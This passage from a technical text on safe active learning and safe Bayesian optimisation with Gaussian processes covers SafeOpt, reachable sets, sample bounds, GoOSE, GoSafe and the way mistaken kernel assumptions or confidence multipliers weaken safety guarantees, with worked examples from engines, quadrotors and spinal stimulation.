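where σ_f is the posterior standard deviation of f, and μ_g and σ_g are the posterior mean and standard deviation of g. The number ν sets how cautious the learner is. If g(x) is Gaussian given the data, ν = 2.33 means that every measured point is safe with probability at least 99%. With ν = 0 the requirement drops to 50%, and the uncertainty about g plays no part.

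Schillinger, Ortelt and colleagues applied the method to the fuel system of a real petrol engine in *Safe Active Learning of a High Pressure Fuel Supply System* (2016). The danger is excessive pressure, so they set the health to 1 − p/p_max, where p is the pressure and p_max the highest pressure allowed. If the predicted pressure at a setting is 90% of the maximum, the predicted health is 0.1. With ν = 2.33, the learner may measure there only if σ_g is at most 0.043.

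Even if each measurement is safe with probability 99%, the risk of at least one unsafe measurement can be large. Schillinger and colleagues write that engineers would usually model a system of this complexity with about 25 measurements. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of them is unsafe could be as high as 25%. To keep this probability to at most 5%, each measurement must be safe with probability 99.8%, which requires ν = 2.88. For 1,000 measurements, ν must be 3.89. We can't assume that most measurements will be much safer than required, because the rule selects points where uncertainty about f is greatest, and these tend to be at the edge of the permitted region.

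Schreiter and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of failure. They tested their method on an inverted pendulum, where the learner explores ways to keep the pendulum upright. The method assumes that the lengthscales and other model parameters are already known, which matters a great deal in practice.

### What an unsafe reading teaches

At some engine settings, the learner can find out only whether the setting is safe. For example, the engine may have to shut down before anyone can read a temperature far above the limit. Schreiter and colleagues therefore built a safety model that accepts both numerical health values and safe-or-unsafe labels.

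Labels are weak evidence. In a one-dimensional example in Schillinger's dissertation, the learner measured five unsafe points in a row, all close together, before it found a safe one. The failed measurements gave no reading of f, so the variance of f was still greatest in the same place. Each label showed only that g was negative at that point, and g could be barely negative there and positive a tiny distance away, so the learner kept trying the next point along.

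To address this, Schillinger dropped the special model and used ordinary regression for g. When tuning a controller, he recorded every unsafe result as a fixed health value, such as −0.1. A lower value makes the learner more cautious. He concedes that this is theoretically flawed because the invented values don't have Gaussian errors, but it worked well in that application.

The engine's speed can't jump from one setting to another, and a route between two safe settings may pass through unsafe ones, so the route needs checking too. Schillinger and colleagues returned the engine to one known safe setting after every measurement and required the safety condition to hold at several points on the way to the next measurement. This works if the straight line from that base setting to every safe setting is also safe. They considered this assumption a good enough approximation for the fuel system.

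### SafeOpt

Sui and colleagues published their algorithm, SafeOpt, in the same year. Its goal is to find a point where f is high, not to map f. A point is safe if f(x) is at least the threshold h, so here one function measures both performance and safety. The learner also needs three things before it starts:

- a seed set S₀ of points known to be safe, since without one it couldn't make a first measurement;
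- confidence intervals that contain f at every point and every step with high probability;
- a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that f(x) and f(x') never differ by more than L times the distance between x and x'.

The domain is a finite list of points. The confidence interval at x has lower limit ℓ_t(x) and upper limit u_t(x). At each step the learner intersects the new interval with all the earlier ones, so the lower limit never falls and the upper limit never rises.

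The learner certifies a new point x' if some point x that it has already certified satisfies

ℓ_t(x) − L · d(x, x') ≥ h,

where d is the distance. In words, even if f is as low at x as the interval allows and then falls as steeply as L allows all the way to x', it is still at or above the threshold when it gets there.

Only two kinds of certified point are worth measuring. A possible expander is a point x that would let the learner certify a new point if its value were at the top of its interval, so that u_t(x) − L · d(x, x') ≥ h for some uncertified x'. A possible maximiser is a point whose upper limit is at least as high as every certified point's lower limit, so it could still be the best of them. Among these points, the learner measures the one with the widest interval.

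The table shows one step for a machine with five speeds. The threshold is 0, and the values at neighbouring speeds differ by at most 1, so L = 1.

| Speed | Confidence interval | Width | Certified | Possible expander | Possible maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.9 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 0.4 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | 1.3 to 1.8 | 0.5 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.4 to 1.1 | 0.7 | yes | yes | no |
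| 5 | −0.8 to 1.9 | 2.7 | no | – | – |

Plain uncertainty sampling would measure speed 5, which may be harmful. Uncertainty sampling confined to the certified speeds would measure speed 1, which can't be the best speed or help certify speed 5. SafeOpt measures speed 4. If speed 4's lower limit rises to 1, the learner certifies speed 5. If speed 4's upper limit drops below 1, measuring the remaining speeds can't certify speed 5, so the learner never tries it, even if it is safe.

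### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

For some kernels, L can be calculated from the norm bound B. The difference f(x) − f(x') is the inner product of f with the difference between the bumps at x and x'. The squared length of that difference is 2 − 2k(x, x'). For the squared exponential kernel with lengthscale ℓ, this is at most r²/ℓ², where r is the distance between x and x', so we can take L = B/ℓ. A temperature field with B = 2 and a lengthscale of 5 metres changes by at most 0.4 degrees per metre. The argument fails for the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, whose functions can be infinitely steep.

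Sui and colleagues also describe a variant that does not need the Lipschitz constant L. It certifies a point when that point's own lower confidence limit is at least h, and they note that in practice this confidence test can replace the Lipschitz test entirely. After a single exact reading, the two tests reach about equally far. If the threshold equals the prior mean, the reading is 1 prior standard deviation above it, and B = 2 under a squared exponential kernel, the Lipschitz test certifies everything within 0.50 lengthscales of the measured point, and the confidence test everything within 0.47. With more data the confidence test has an advantage, because the posterior combines all the readings, whereas the Lipschitz test extrapolates from one point at a time.

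### How far certification can reach

Noisy readings never determine f exactly, so suppose the learner can find f to within ε at any point it may measure. Starting from a set S of safe points, it can then certify every x' for which some x in S has

f(x) − ε − L · d(x, x') ≥ h.

Sui and colleagues write R_ε(S) for S together with these new points. The learner can then measure the new points and apply the rule again, repeating until the set stops growing. The final set, R̄_ε(S₀), is the reachable set. No learner that knows f only to within ε and relies on the Lipschitz test can certify any point outside it.

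Take a line with f(x) = 1 − x/2, a threshold of h = 0, L = 1 and ε = 0.2, and let the seed set contain only the point 0. All points up to x = 2 are safe. At 0 the value is 1, so the learner can count on 0.8 and certifies everything up to 0.8. At 0.8 the value is 0.6, of which it can count on 0.4, so the frontier moves to 1.2. In general a frontier at x moves to 0.8 + x/2, which gives

0, 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.55, …

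The frontier converges to 1.6, where f equals ε. The learner never certifies the points between 1.6 and 2, because at 1.6 it can't confirm any margin above the threshold.

In this example, L affects how fast the frontier moves but not where it ends up. The frontier takes four rounds to reach 1.5 with L = 1 and ten with L = 2. With L = 0.5, the true slope, it reaches 1.6 in one round. On a finite list of points, which SafeOpt assumes, L also affects the limit, because the frontier stops when it can't reach the next point on the list. If the points are 0.1 apart, it stops at 1.5 with L = 1 and at 1.3 with L = 2.

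Now suppose f is negative between 2 and 3 and well above the threshold beyond 3. The learner never certifies the safe region beyond 3, however good the settings there are and however precise the readings. If x certifies x', then f is at least h at every point no farther from x than x' is. On a line, this includes all the points between them, so a certified point on one side of a harmful gap can't certify a point on the other side. With two or more coordinates, the learner may be able to go around a harmful region, but it can't enter a safe region completely surrounded by harmful points. *GoSafe* (2021) starts from this limitation of SafeOpt and looks for ways to cross harmful regions.

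### The guarantee

Let f*_ε be the highest value of f in the reachable set R̄_ε(S₀), and let the learner recommend the certified point with the highest lower confidence limit. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of the following hold:

- every measured point is safe, so f(x_t) ≥ h at every step t;
- from some step t* onwards, the recommended point has a value of at least f*_ε − ε.

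A single failure probability δ covers all the learner's measurements, so we don't have to multiply it by the number of measurements, as we do with the 99% rule. The theorem assumes that f has norm at most B, that L is correct, that every point in the seed set is safe, and that the noise is bounded and has mean zero whatever happened before. The guarantee may fail if any of these assumptions is wrong.

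The benchmark is the best reachable point, which may be worse than the best point overall. In the example with the gap, the recommended setting's value is within 0.2 of the best in the first safe region, but the theorem does not bound how much better the second region might be.

To prove the safety half, suppose all the confidence intervals hold. The seed points are safe by assumption. If x certifies x', then f(x') ≥ f(x) − L · d(x, x') ≥ ℓ_t(x) − L · d(x, x') ≥ h. Every certified point is therefore safe, and the learner measures only certified points.

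For the other half, Sui and colleagues divide the run into stages, each lasting as long as the certified set stays the same.

1. Within a stage, the sets of expanders and maximisers can only shrink, and no interval gets wider. The width at the measured point therefore never rises from one step to the next.
2. This makes the last width in a stage no larger than the average, and the information argument for uncertainty sampling applies. After T steps in one stage, the squared width at the measured point is at most C₁ β γ_T / T, with C₁ = 8/log(1 + 1/λ²).
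3. Once every expander's interval is narrower than ε, either the certified set grows at the next update or it already contains the whole reachable set. Suppose some reachable point is still missing. Then there is a certified x and an uncertified x' with f(x) − ε − L · d(x, x') ≥ h. Since u_t(x) is at least f(x), x is a possible expander, so its interval is narrower than ε. Its lower limit is then above f(x) − ε, which is enough to certify x'.
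4. When the certified set contains the reachable set and the maximisers' intervals are also narrower than ε, the recommended point is within ε of the best reachable one. Either the best reachable point is still a possible maximiser, in which case its lower limit is within ε of its value and the recommended point's lower limit is at least as high, or it has dropped out because another point is better.

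### Reading the sample bound

Each new stage adds at least one point to the certified set, and the learner can never certify more points than there are in R̄₀(S₀), the set it could reach with exact knowledge of f. Multiplying the length of a stage by the number of stages gives the theorem's condition for t*, which is the smallest whole number with

t* / (β γ_t*) ≥ C₁ (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε².

The vertical bars stand for the number of points. Without the factor containing that number, this is the condition under which uncertainty sampling would shrink every interval to width ε. SafeOpt has to meet this condition once per stage, and the proof allows for the worst case, in which every stage adds only one point.

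That bound is very pessimistic. In the sloping line example, with points 0.1 apart from 0 to 2, a learner with exact knowledge could reach 20 of the 21 points, so the factor is 21. But if it measured to within 0.2 before each expansion, it would stop after only four expansions, with the frontier moving from 0 to 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5. Halving the spacing between the points nearly doubles the bound, from a factor of 21 to 41, although the problem is hardly any harder. For the variant that also certifies points by their own confidence limits, the factor is the number of points in the entire domain, including harmful ones.

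The confidence multiplier inflates the bound much more. Sui and colleagues use the very wide 2009 interval of Srinivas and colleagues. For the sloping line, with a prior variance of 1, a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the theorem then requires more than six trillion measurements, even if one replaces γ_t by the information that readings at a single point would give. The proof works with any intervals that hold at all points and all steps, so one can substitute the later interval of Chowdhury and Gopalan. With B = 2, the same calculation gives at least 850,000 measurements, which is still too many to help plan an experiment with 21 settings. The theorem does show that the number is finite and that safety holds from the first measurement, however long the rest takes.

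### What happened in the experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, which may measure anywhere, and with Safe-UCB, a simpler rule that applies the GP-UCB score only to certified points. Their first test matched the theory's assumptions as closely as possible. They drew 100 functions from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel on a grid of 50 × 50 points. On each function, they ran each algorithm from 100 random safe starting points, taking 100 measurements per run. They estimated L from the slopes of functions drawn from the same process.

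SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely measured below the threshold, while GP-UCB did so regularly. SafeOpt also found better points than Safe-UCB on average. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck at a local maximum because it never measured points just above the threshold, which have low scores, even when measuring them would have allowed it to certify more points as safe. GP-UCB found better points than either, including some better than any the safe methods could reach.

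The second test used a data set in which 943 people rated 1,682 films on a scale from 1 to 5. A recommendation counted as harmful if the viewer's rating was below the average of all ratings. The algorithms ran for 300 steps and could recommend only films that the viewer had rated. One viewer's seed set was *Return of the Jedi*, rated 5. SafeOpt's first four recommendations for this viewer were *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the viewer had rated above the average. GP-UCB's fourth was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the viewer had rated below it. Across the test viewers, GP-UCB made its first harmful recommendation considerably earlier than SafeOpt and Safe-UCB, though these two also occasionally made harmful recommendations. SafeOpt explored slightly more of the reachable films than Safe-UCB.

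The third test used data on spinal stimulation, the application that motivated the work, but from rats with spinal cord injuries rather than human patients. Each electrode configuration is described by four coordinates for the positions of the cathode and the anode, and the function's value is the resulting activity in the leg muscles. The data covered 351 stimulations with 126 different configurations. GP-UCB soon chose a configuration below the safety threshold, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set. The average response was about the same for SafeOpt and Safe-UCB, and clearly better than for GP-UCB, because the bad configurations GP-UCB tried lowered its average.

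These results support the claim that certification prevents most harmful measurements when the model is good, but they are weaker evidence about a new patient. Sui and colleagues fitted the kernel to the recorded stimulations, so the algorithm began with a model that reflected how responses vary between configurations. A physician starting with a new patient would have only a seed set and perhaps data from other patients. The experiments also give little reason to prefer SafeOpt to Safe-UCB on safety, since both certify points in the same way. SafeOpt's advantage is that it deliberately expands the certified set, which mattered most in the synthetic test.

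### When good performance isn't the same as safety

SafeOpt treats harm as poor performance. This suits a painful stimulation or a disliked film, but not a robot whose controller follows its path closely on average and occasionally overshoots and hits something. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore combines SafeOpt with a separate safety model like Schreiter and colleagues'. It has one performance function f and any number of safety functions g₁, g₂, …, each of which must stay at or above zero. A safety function might be the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle during a test run.

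To keep SafeOpt's theory, they combine the performance function f and the safety functions g_i into one function by adding a coordinate i to the domain. The combined function equals f when i = 0 and g_i otherwise. A single Gaussian process models it, and the kernel can include correlations between performance and safety. Each test run measures all the functions at once.

They proved guarantees similar to those of Sui and colleagues and used the method to tune the controller of a real quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. They write that a seed set is often easy to find for robots, because a simulation or an engineer's knowledge can supply settings that are safe even if they perform poorly. They also added flying speed as an input that the learner doesn't choose, so what it learned at one speed helped it certify settings at another.

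## What safety costs in measurements and in unexplored ground

A learner that measures only points certified as safe needs extra measurements to certify each new point, takes some measurements at safe points that are irrelevant to its goal, and never reaches some points that are in fact safe. There are ways to reduce each of these problems, but each works only under certain conditions.

### The most uncertain safe point may reveal little about the frontier

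SafeOpt and the method of Schreiter and colleagues both measure the most uncertain point among those they allow. But to certify a new point z, the learner has to learn about z, and a measurement at x helps only if the values at x and z are strongly correlated. Let ρ be their posterior correlation. By the update formula, a measurement at x removes the fraction

q = ρ² σ²_T(x) / (σ²_T(x) + λ²)

of the variance at z. A point deep inside the certified set can have a high variance and still give a very small q.

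*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) chooses measurements by how much they reveal about whether other points are safe. It measures the uncertainty about whether a point z is safe by the entropy of the yes-or-no answer. The entropy is 0.69 when the predicted value at z equals the safety threshold, 0.44 when the two are one posterior standard deviation apart, and 0.11 when they are two standard deviations apart.

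To average this entropy over the possible readings at x, they replace it with a bell-shaped curve that matches it almost exactly. The expected information about z is then

ln 2 · [exp(−0.46 m²) − √((1 − q)/a) · exp(−0.46 m²/a)], with a = 1 − 0.08q.

This quantity rises with q and falls with m. At each step, the learner maximizes it over all certified points x and all points z in the domain, then measures at the maximizing x.

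For example, suppose λ² = 0.1 and the learner can measure either of two certified points.

| | Variance | Correlation with z | Share of z's variance removed | Information if m = 0 | Information if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior point | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3% | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| Frontier point | 0.2 | 0.7 | 33% | 0.117 | 0.023 |

Uncertainty sampling inside the certified set picks the interior point, although the frontier point gives about ten times as much information about z.

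Bottero and colleagues tested the information criterion on 100 functions drawn from a two-dimensional Gaussian process, with 100 measurements each. They compared it with a SafeOpt-style rule, which measures the most uncertain possible expander, for several values of the Lipschitz constant L. With L = 0, every certified point counts as a possible expander, so the rule becomes uncertainty sampling inside the certified set. The information criterion certified the domain faster than the SafeOpt-style rule at every value of L tested. On average, between 0.01% and 0.05% of the measurements in a run were unsafe, whichever method chose them.

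The gain was smaller against a version of the rule that finds expanders from the Gaussian process itself, without L, which did about as well as the information criterion. In a test with much smoother functions, the criterion and the SafeOpt-style rule eventually certified the same region, so the choice of rule there affected only the speed.

The criterion's advantage is clearer when some measurements are noisier than others. It avoids noisy points because q includes the noise variance λ², which a rule based on σ_T(x) alone ignores. In nine and ten dimensions, with two equally good peaks and different noise levels around them, it found better safe points than the other methods, which stayed closer to the starting point.

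The guarantee for this criterion is weaker than for uncertainty sampling. If the certified set stops growing, the variance inside it eventually falls below any chosen level v, but the bound on the number of measurements contains the factor exp(0.46 M²/v), where M limits the size of the posterior mean. For M = 2 and v = 0.01, that factor exceeds 10⁷⁹. It is so large because the criterion rarely chooses points that are already clearly safe. For example, a point with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 lies 20 standard deviations above a threshold of 0, so measuring there reveals almost nothing about safety.

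Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, added a second criterion, the information a reading gives about the highest safe value, and had the learner use whichever of the two is larger. They prove that on a finite domain the learner finds the best point it can safely reach. On 50 functions drawn from a Gaussian process, the method did about as well as SafeOpt. Using only the information about the highest value, restricted to certified points, worked well when one function measured both performance and safety, but very badly when the two were separate functions, because this criterion then gave little value to measurements near the edge of the certified set.

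### Learning about points that nobody may measure

A more general approach, called transductive active learning, lets the user name the points of interest. Bottero and colleagues describe one such method, ITL, which Hübotter and others published in 2024. ITL has a set of target points, whose values are to be learned, and a set of points that may be measured, and the two need not overlap. At each step, it takes the permitted measurement that gives the most information about the target values.

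For a Gaussian process, this information is

½ log[(σ²_T(x) + λ²) / (σ²_T(x | targets) + λ²)],

where σ²_T(x | targets) is the variance that would remain at x if the learner knew all the target values. If the targets are the whole domain, that remaining variance is zero, and the formula becomes the information gain that uncertainty sampling maximises. With a single target z, it equals −½ log(1 − q), so it ranks the possible measurements in the same order as the criterion of Bottero and colleagues does for that z. In the example above, the interior point gives 0.017 and the frontier point 0.198.

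ITL can be used for safe optimisation by permitting measurements only at certified points and targeting every point that could still be the best. The learner then studies an uncertified region only if the best point might be there.

### Certifying only what the goal needs

In StageOpt, which Sui, Zhuang and others published in 2018, the learner first expands the certified set as far as it can by measuring the most uncertain possible expander, and only then looks for the best point inside the set. This is simple, but the learner may explore a lot of irrelevant ground. On the sloping line from the discussion of SafeOpt, where the seed point 0 is also the best point, StageOpt would still push the frontier out to 1.5 before starting to optimise.

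*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) proposes GoOSE, an add-on that certifies the safety of only the points another algorithm selects. The other algorithm can ignore safety, as GP-UCB does.

1. GoOSE rules out every point that the learner could not certify even if f were as high as the confidence intervals allow.
2. The other algorithm suggests one of the remaining points.
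3. If the suggestion is already certified, the learner measures it.
4. If not, the learner measures certified points that could help to certify the suggestion or a point on the way to it. It continues until it has either certified the suggestion or ruled it out, in which case it asks for another.

In the earlier example of a machine with five speeds, speed 5 had the highest upper limit, 1.9, but was not yet certified. GP-UCB would suggest speed 5, so GoOSE would measure speed 4, as SafeOpt does. Now suppose the upper limit at speed 5 were 1.7. GP-UCB would then suggest speed 3, with an upper limit of 1.8, and the learner could measure it at once. SafeOpt would still measure speed 4, because it has the widest interval.

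Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeOpt and StageOpt on 40 one-dimensional and 10 two-dimensional functions drawn from a Gaussian process. GoOSE's average regret fell faster, especially in two dimensions, where the certified set has a longer boundary and most of that boundary is irrelevant to finding the best point.

They also simulated a Mars rover that had to find a safe path to a given destination, using 64 scenarios with real terrain data. The table compares GoOSE and another goal-directed method, SEO, with an earlier method that explores without regard to the destination.

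| Method | Measurements before finding a path | Travel cost | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring without a goal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SEO | 38.4% | 0.7% | 518% |
| GoOSE | 30.0% | 12.7% | 37.8% |

SEO travelled much less because it minimises travel cost, but it doesn't guarantee finding a path when one exists.

GoOSE's worst-case bound is essentially the same as SafeOpt's, because the algorithm whose proposals GoOSE checks for safety may propose every point. If the goal is an accurate map of the whole function, every safe point matters, so GoOSE can save few measurements.

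### Crossing a harmful gap

Neither GoOSE nor a better choice of measurements lets the learner reach a safe region on the far side of a harmful one. *GoSafe* gives a method for reaching such regions with robots and similar systems. A robot takes time to fall over, so an observer can often see the danger and intervene. SafeOpt doesn't use this time because it treats each test as a single event that is either safe or harmful.

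The GoSafe algorithm therefore tracks which controller settings are safe from which starting states. For a robot balancing a pole, the state includes the pole's angle and speed. The algorithm has three stages.

1. Run SafeOpt on the controller settings, always starting from the normal state.
2. Explore other starting states, to learn which settings can recover from which states.
3. Try settings outside the certified set while watching the state. If it reaches the edge of the states known to be safe, switch to a backup setting that can recover from there.

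If a test in stage 3 ends without an intervention, the learner adds the new setting to the certified set and explores around it with stages 1 and 2. If the learner had to intervene, the setting may still be safe, and the learner can try it again once it knows more safe states.

GoSafe requires that harm depends on the states the system passes through, and that the learner can observe these states and switch controllers in time. A drug dose doesn't meet these conditions, because the learner can't withdraw it once the patient has swallowed it. To guarantee finding the best setting overall, GoSafe also assumes that under that setting the system stays within states the learner can learn are safe. Otherwise the learner interrupts every test of that setting and never finds out how good it is.

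The test in *GoSafe* used a real Furuta pendulum, a pole balanced on the end of a rotating arm. After 20 tests with SafeOpt, the learner ran 100 tests on other starting states and then searched for new settings. It had to interrupt most of these later tests, but it found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never dropped. A method that tolerates failures found a similar controller after 28 tests in one run and 18 in another, but the pole fell 10 and 7 times. On this device, avoiding these falls took more than a hundred extra tests. The comparison isn't quite even, because the faster method used a longer lengthscale.

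### How much the theorems charge

A learner with a large enough seed set may not need to cross the gap. In *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) study a learner that first measures random seed points and then applies GP-UCB to the points certified as safe. They assume that f and the safety function g are draws from Gaussian processes. They compare the learner with the best point x* whose safety value is at least h + ε, even if a harmful region separates x* from the seed set.

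The lower confidence limit at x* is at least g(x*) − 2β^(1/2)σ(x*), where σ is the posterior standard deviation of g. The learner therefore certifies x* once β^(1/2)σ(x*) is at most ε/2. If the opening phase lasts T′ measurements, the cumulative regret is at most

D · T′ + √(C₁ T β γ_T), with C₁ = 8/log(1 + 1/λ²),

where D is the largest difference between two values of f. The second term is the usual bound for GP-UCB. The first is the price of caution, and for a fixed ε it grows only like log T, because T′ is proportional to β/ε². In the long run, safety therefore adds almost nothing to the average regret.

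For realistic T, though, the formula for T′ requires a long opening phase. With the settings Amani and colleagues used in their experiment, it requires more than 70,000 opening measurements, while the experiment had only 500 measurements in total. They ended the opening phase after at most 100. They say that the loose constants in the existing guarantees make it hard to compare methods.

The seed set must also determine the safety function everywhere. If that function is a quadratic polynomial in two variables, six well-chosen points suffice. For the squared exponential kernel, the required number is of order (d + log(T/ε))^d. If the constant is 1, that is about 160 points in their two-dimensional experiment, which had only 100 points in all. Their method beat SafeOpt and StageOpt when the seed set was large but did poorly when it was small.

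Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, give a bound for continuous domains. Their learner may measure any certified point whose confidence interval is at least ε wide, and it stops when there are none left. The proof is short. Each measurement contributes at least ε² to the sum of the squared widths, and the information argument limits that sum to C₁βγ_n. The number of measurements n therefore satisfies

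n ≤ C₁ β γ_n / ε².

SafeOpt's bound multiplies a similar expression by the number of reachable points. The bound here doesn't have that factor, because a single limit on total information covers all the measurements, even as the certified set grows. For the sloping line, removing the factor lowers the bound from at least 850,000 measurements to about 28,000. The argument doesn't need a continuous domain, which suggests that the extra factor comes from SafeOpt's proof.

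| Method | Function | Seed set | What the learner achieves | Main term of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | Fixed, norm at most B | Any safe points | Recommends a point within ε of the best reachable one | βγ/ε² times the number of reachable points |
| Amani and colleagues | Random draw | Many varied safe points | Low cumulative regret | Dβ/ε² + √(Tβγ_T) |
| Prajapat and colleagues | Fixed, norm at most B | A safe starting region | Knows the safety function to within ε at every certified point | βγ/ε² |

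For a fixed function, a cautious learner also needs the wider confidence interval. As ε shrinks, the bound of Prajapat and colleagues therefore grows as fast as the number of measurements required by the older simple-regret bound, γ_T/√T. Like the older bound, it gives no guarantee for rough functions in many dimensions.

Working in rounds, as phased elimination does, should avoid this loss if the certified set stays fixed within each round.

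### Does safety have to cost anything?

Some of the extra measurements and unexplored ground are unavoidable for any safe method, though these bounds don't show this because they are all upper limits. Suppose a point x′ is safe under a function f but harmful under another function f′. Both functions have norm at most B, and they differ by at most ε at every point the learner can certify as safe without measuring x′. A learner that must avoid harm under both functions can't measure x′ until its readings rule out f′.

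With Gaussian noise of standard deviation R, suppose the learner measures x′ with probability at least 1 − δ under f and at most δ under f′. Before it measures x′ under f, it then needs on average at least

(2R²/ε²) (1 − 2δ) log((1 − δ)/δ)

other readings. For R = 0.5, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, that is 33 readings. A learner free to measure anywhere could measure x′ straight away.

If f and f′ agree at every point the learner can certify, no number of readings at those points can distinguish them. This can easily happen under a Matérn kernel, because a function can be zero at all the certified points and still dip sharply at x′. If such a dip could make x′ harmful without raising the norm above B, a learner that guarantees safety for every function in the class must leave x′ unmeasured, even if it is safe. This limit comes from the guarantee, so a better algorithm can't remove it. GoSafe gets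 around it because an interrupted test still gives information about x′.

### On quadrotors and engines

In practice, engineers usually take far fewer measurements than the theorems require, because they use narrower confidence intervals. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned the controller of a real quadrotor with intervals of two standard deviations either side of the mean. On the sloping line, the theoretical multiplier is about 6.2. The number of measurements needed to reach a given accuracy at a point is roughly proportional to the square of the multiplier, so using 2 instead cuts that number by about nine-tenths. Bottero and colleagues also used 2 in their tests, and Turchetta and colleagues used 3. With such a fixed multiplier, the theorems' guarantee for the whole run no longer applies.

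The quadrotor method also doesn't need a Lipschitz constant. To find out whether a certified setting could expand the certified set, the learner adds an imaginary reading at the top of that setting's confidence interval and checks whether the updated model would certify anything new. Berkenkamp and colleagues report that the quadrotor never failed during the experiments.

The output of an engine or a pump can depend on recent inputs as well as the current setting. *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong, 2024) extends uncertainty sampling to such systems by choosing short ramps of inputs instead of single points, and uses a high-pressure fluid system as an example. The learner plans one ramp at a time and requires the whole ramp to be safe with probability above 1 − α. Among the ramps that meet this requirement, it chooses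 the one whose outputs are jointly most uncertain, as measured by the determinant of their posterior covariance matrix.

Zimmer and colleagues divide the total risk they accept equally among the planned ramps. The user can't set the accepted risk, α, to zero, because a Gaussian model always leaves some chance of harm at a new point. Zimmer and colleagues note that a learner required to be completely safe would never leave the area where it started.

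## When the safety guarantee rests on wrong assumptions

A safe learner uses its model to calculate the probability of harm, so that probability is only as accurate as the model. SafeOpt needs four inputs before the first measurement, in addition to a seed set of safe points.

| Input | Dangerous error | Can the learner check it without risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel and lengthscale | Too smooth or too long | Partly, from the readings |
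| Norm bound B | Too low | No |
| Lipschitz constant L | Too low | No |
| Noise level | Too low | Yes, by repeating measurements at a seed point |

Overly cautious assumptions usually only slow learning, though very cautious ones may keep the learner from ever leaving the seed set. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) recommends measuring the first setting repeatedly to find a plausible range for the noise. Twenty repeats estimate the standard deviation of Gaussian noise with a standard error of about 16%, although the noise may differ at other settings.

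### A lengthscale that is too long

Suppose a machine has one adjustable setting, and any value of f below 0 is harmful. Exact readings with the setting at 0 and 2 both give 0.5, but the true value at 1 is −0.3. The function's true lengthscale is 1, but the learner might assume it is 4. The learner uses a squared exponential kernel with a prior standard deviation of 1, and certifies a value of the setting as safe if the posterior mean minus two posterior standard deviations is at least 0.

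| Assumed lengthscale | Posterior mean at setting 1 | Posterior standard deviation | Confidence interval | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.59 | −0.65 to 1.72 | no |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.044 | 0.43 to 0.60 | yes |

The true value is an unremarkable 1.4 standard deviations below the mean with the right lengthscale, but 18 with the wrong one.

Plain uncertainty sampling would treat setting 1 as almost known and measure elsewhere, leaving an error of 0.8 in the map. A safe learner would classify that setting as safe to measure, and measuring there would do harm. The same problem occurs at the edge of the certified set. In the earlier comparison with the Lipschitz test, the confidence test certified everything within 0.47 lengthscales of a single exact reading. If the assumed lengthscale is four times too long, that distance is 1.9 true lengthscales, where the true correlation with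 the measured point is only 0.17.

Fitting the lengthscale to the readings doesn't reliably help. In this example, the two equal readings are 2.3 times as likely under a lengthscale of 4 as under 1, and longer lengthscales make them more likely still. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, warn that this is a common problem with small data sets, which short and long lengthscales can explain equally well. A safe learner faces this problem at the start, when it has only a few readings, all from a small region.

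### A multiplier of eight hundred

Even with a correct kernel, SafeOpt's original confidence intervals are too wide to use. Sui and colleagues adopt the 2009 multiplier of Srinivas and colleagues, β^(1/2), with

β = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ).

In this formula, B bounds the squared norm, so a function of norm 10 requires B = 100. With γ_t = 5, t = 100 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm of t/δ = 2,000 is 7.6 and its cube is 439, so the second term is about 659,000. The first term adds only 200. The square root of the sum is 812, so each confidence interval extends about 800 posterior standard deviations on either side of the mean.

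If the noise standard deviation is a tenth of the prior's, narrowing such an interval to one prior standard deviation on each side takes about 6,600 readings at a single point, and few people tuning a robot could take that many. Chowdhury and Gopalan's later interval has a multiplier of about 14 for the same γ_t, δ and norm, if the noise is as large as the model assumes.

Engineers use small constants, like the 2 and 3 in the experiments described earlier, because the proven multipliers are this large. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) write in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that they know of no implementation that used a proven value. They infer from the descriptions that even the original SafeOpt experiments used some such shortcut.

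A multiplier of 2 is far too small to guarantee safety for every fixed function of norm 10, because the error can reach 10 posterior standard deviations even without noise. An engineer could search by trial and error for a multiplier that works, but on a real machine the failed trials would cause the harm that the method is meant to prevent.

### Testing the shortcut

To see how often a multiplier of 2 fails, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions of norm 10 under a squared exponential kernel. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel. On average, the function left the confidence band somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the band probably failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others. They describe taking readings at inputs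 between 0 and 1 but checking the band from −2 to 2, so many of the failures may have been far from any data.

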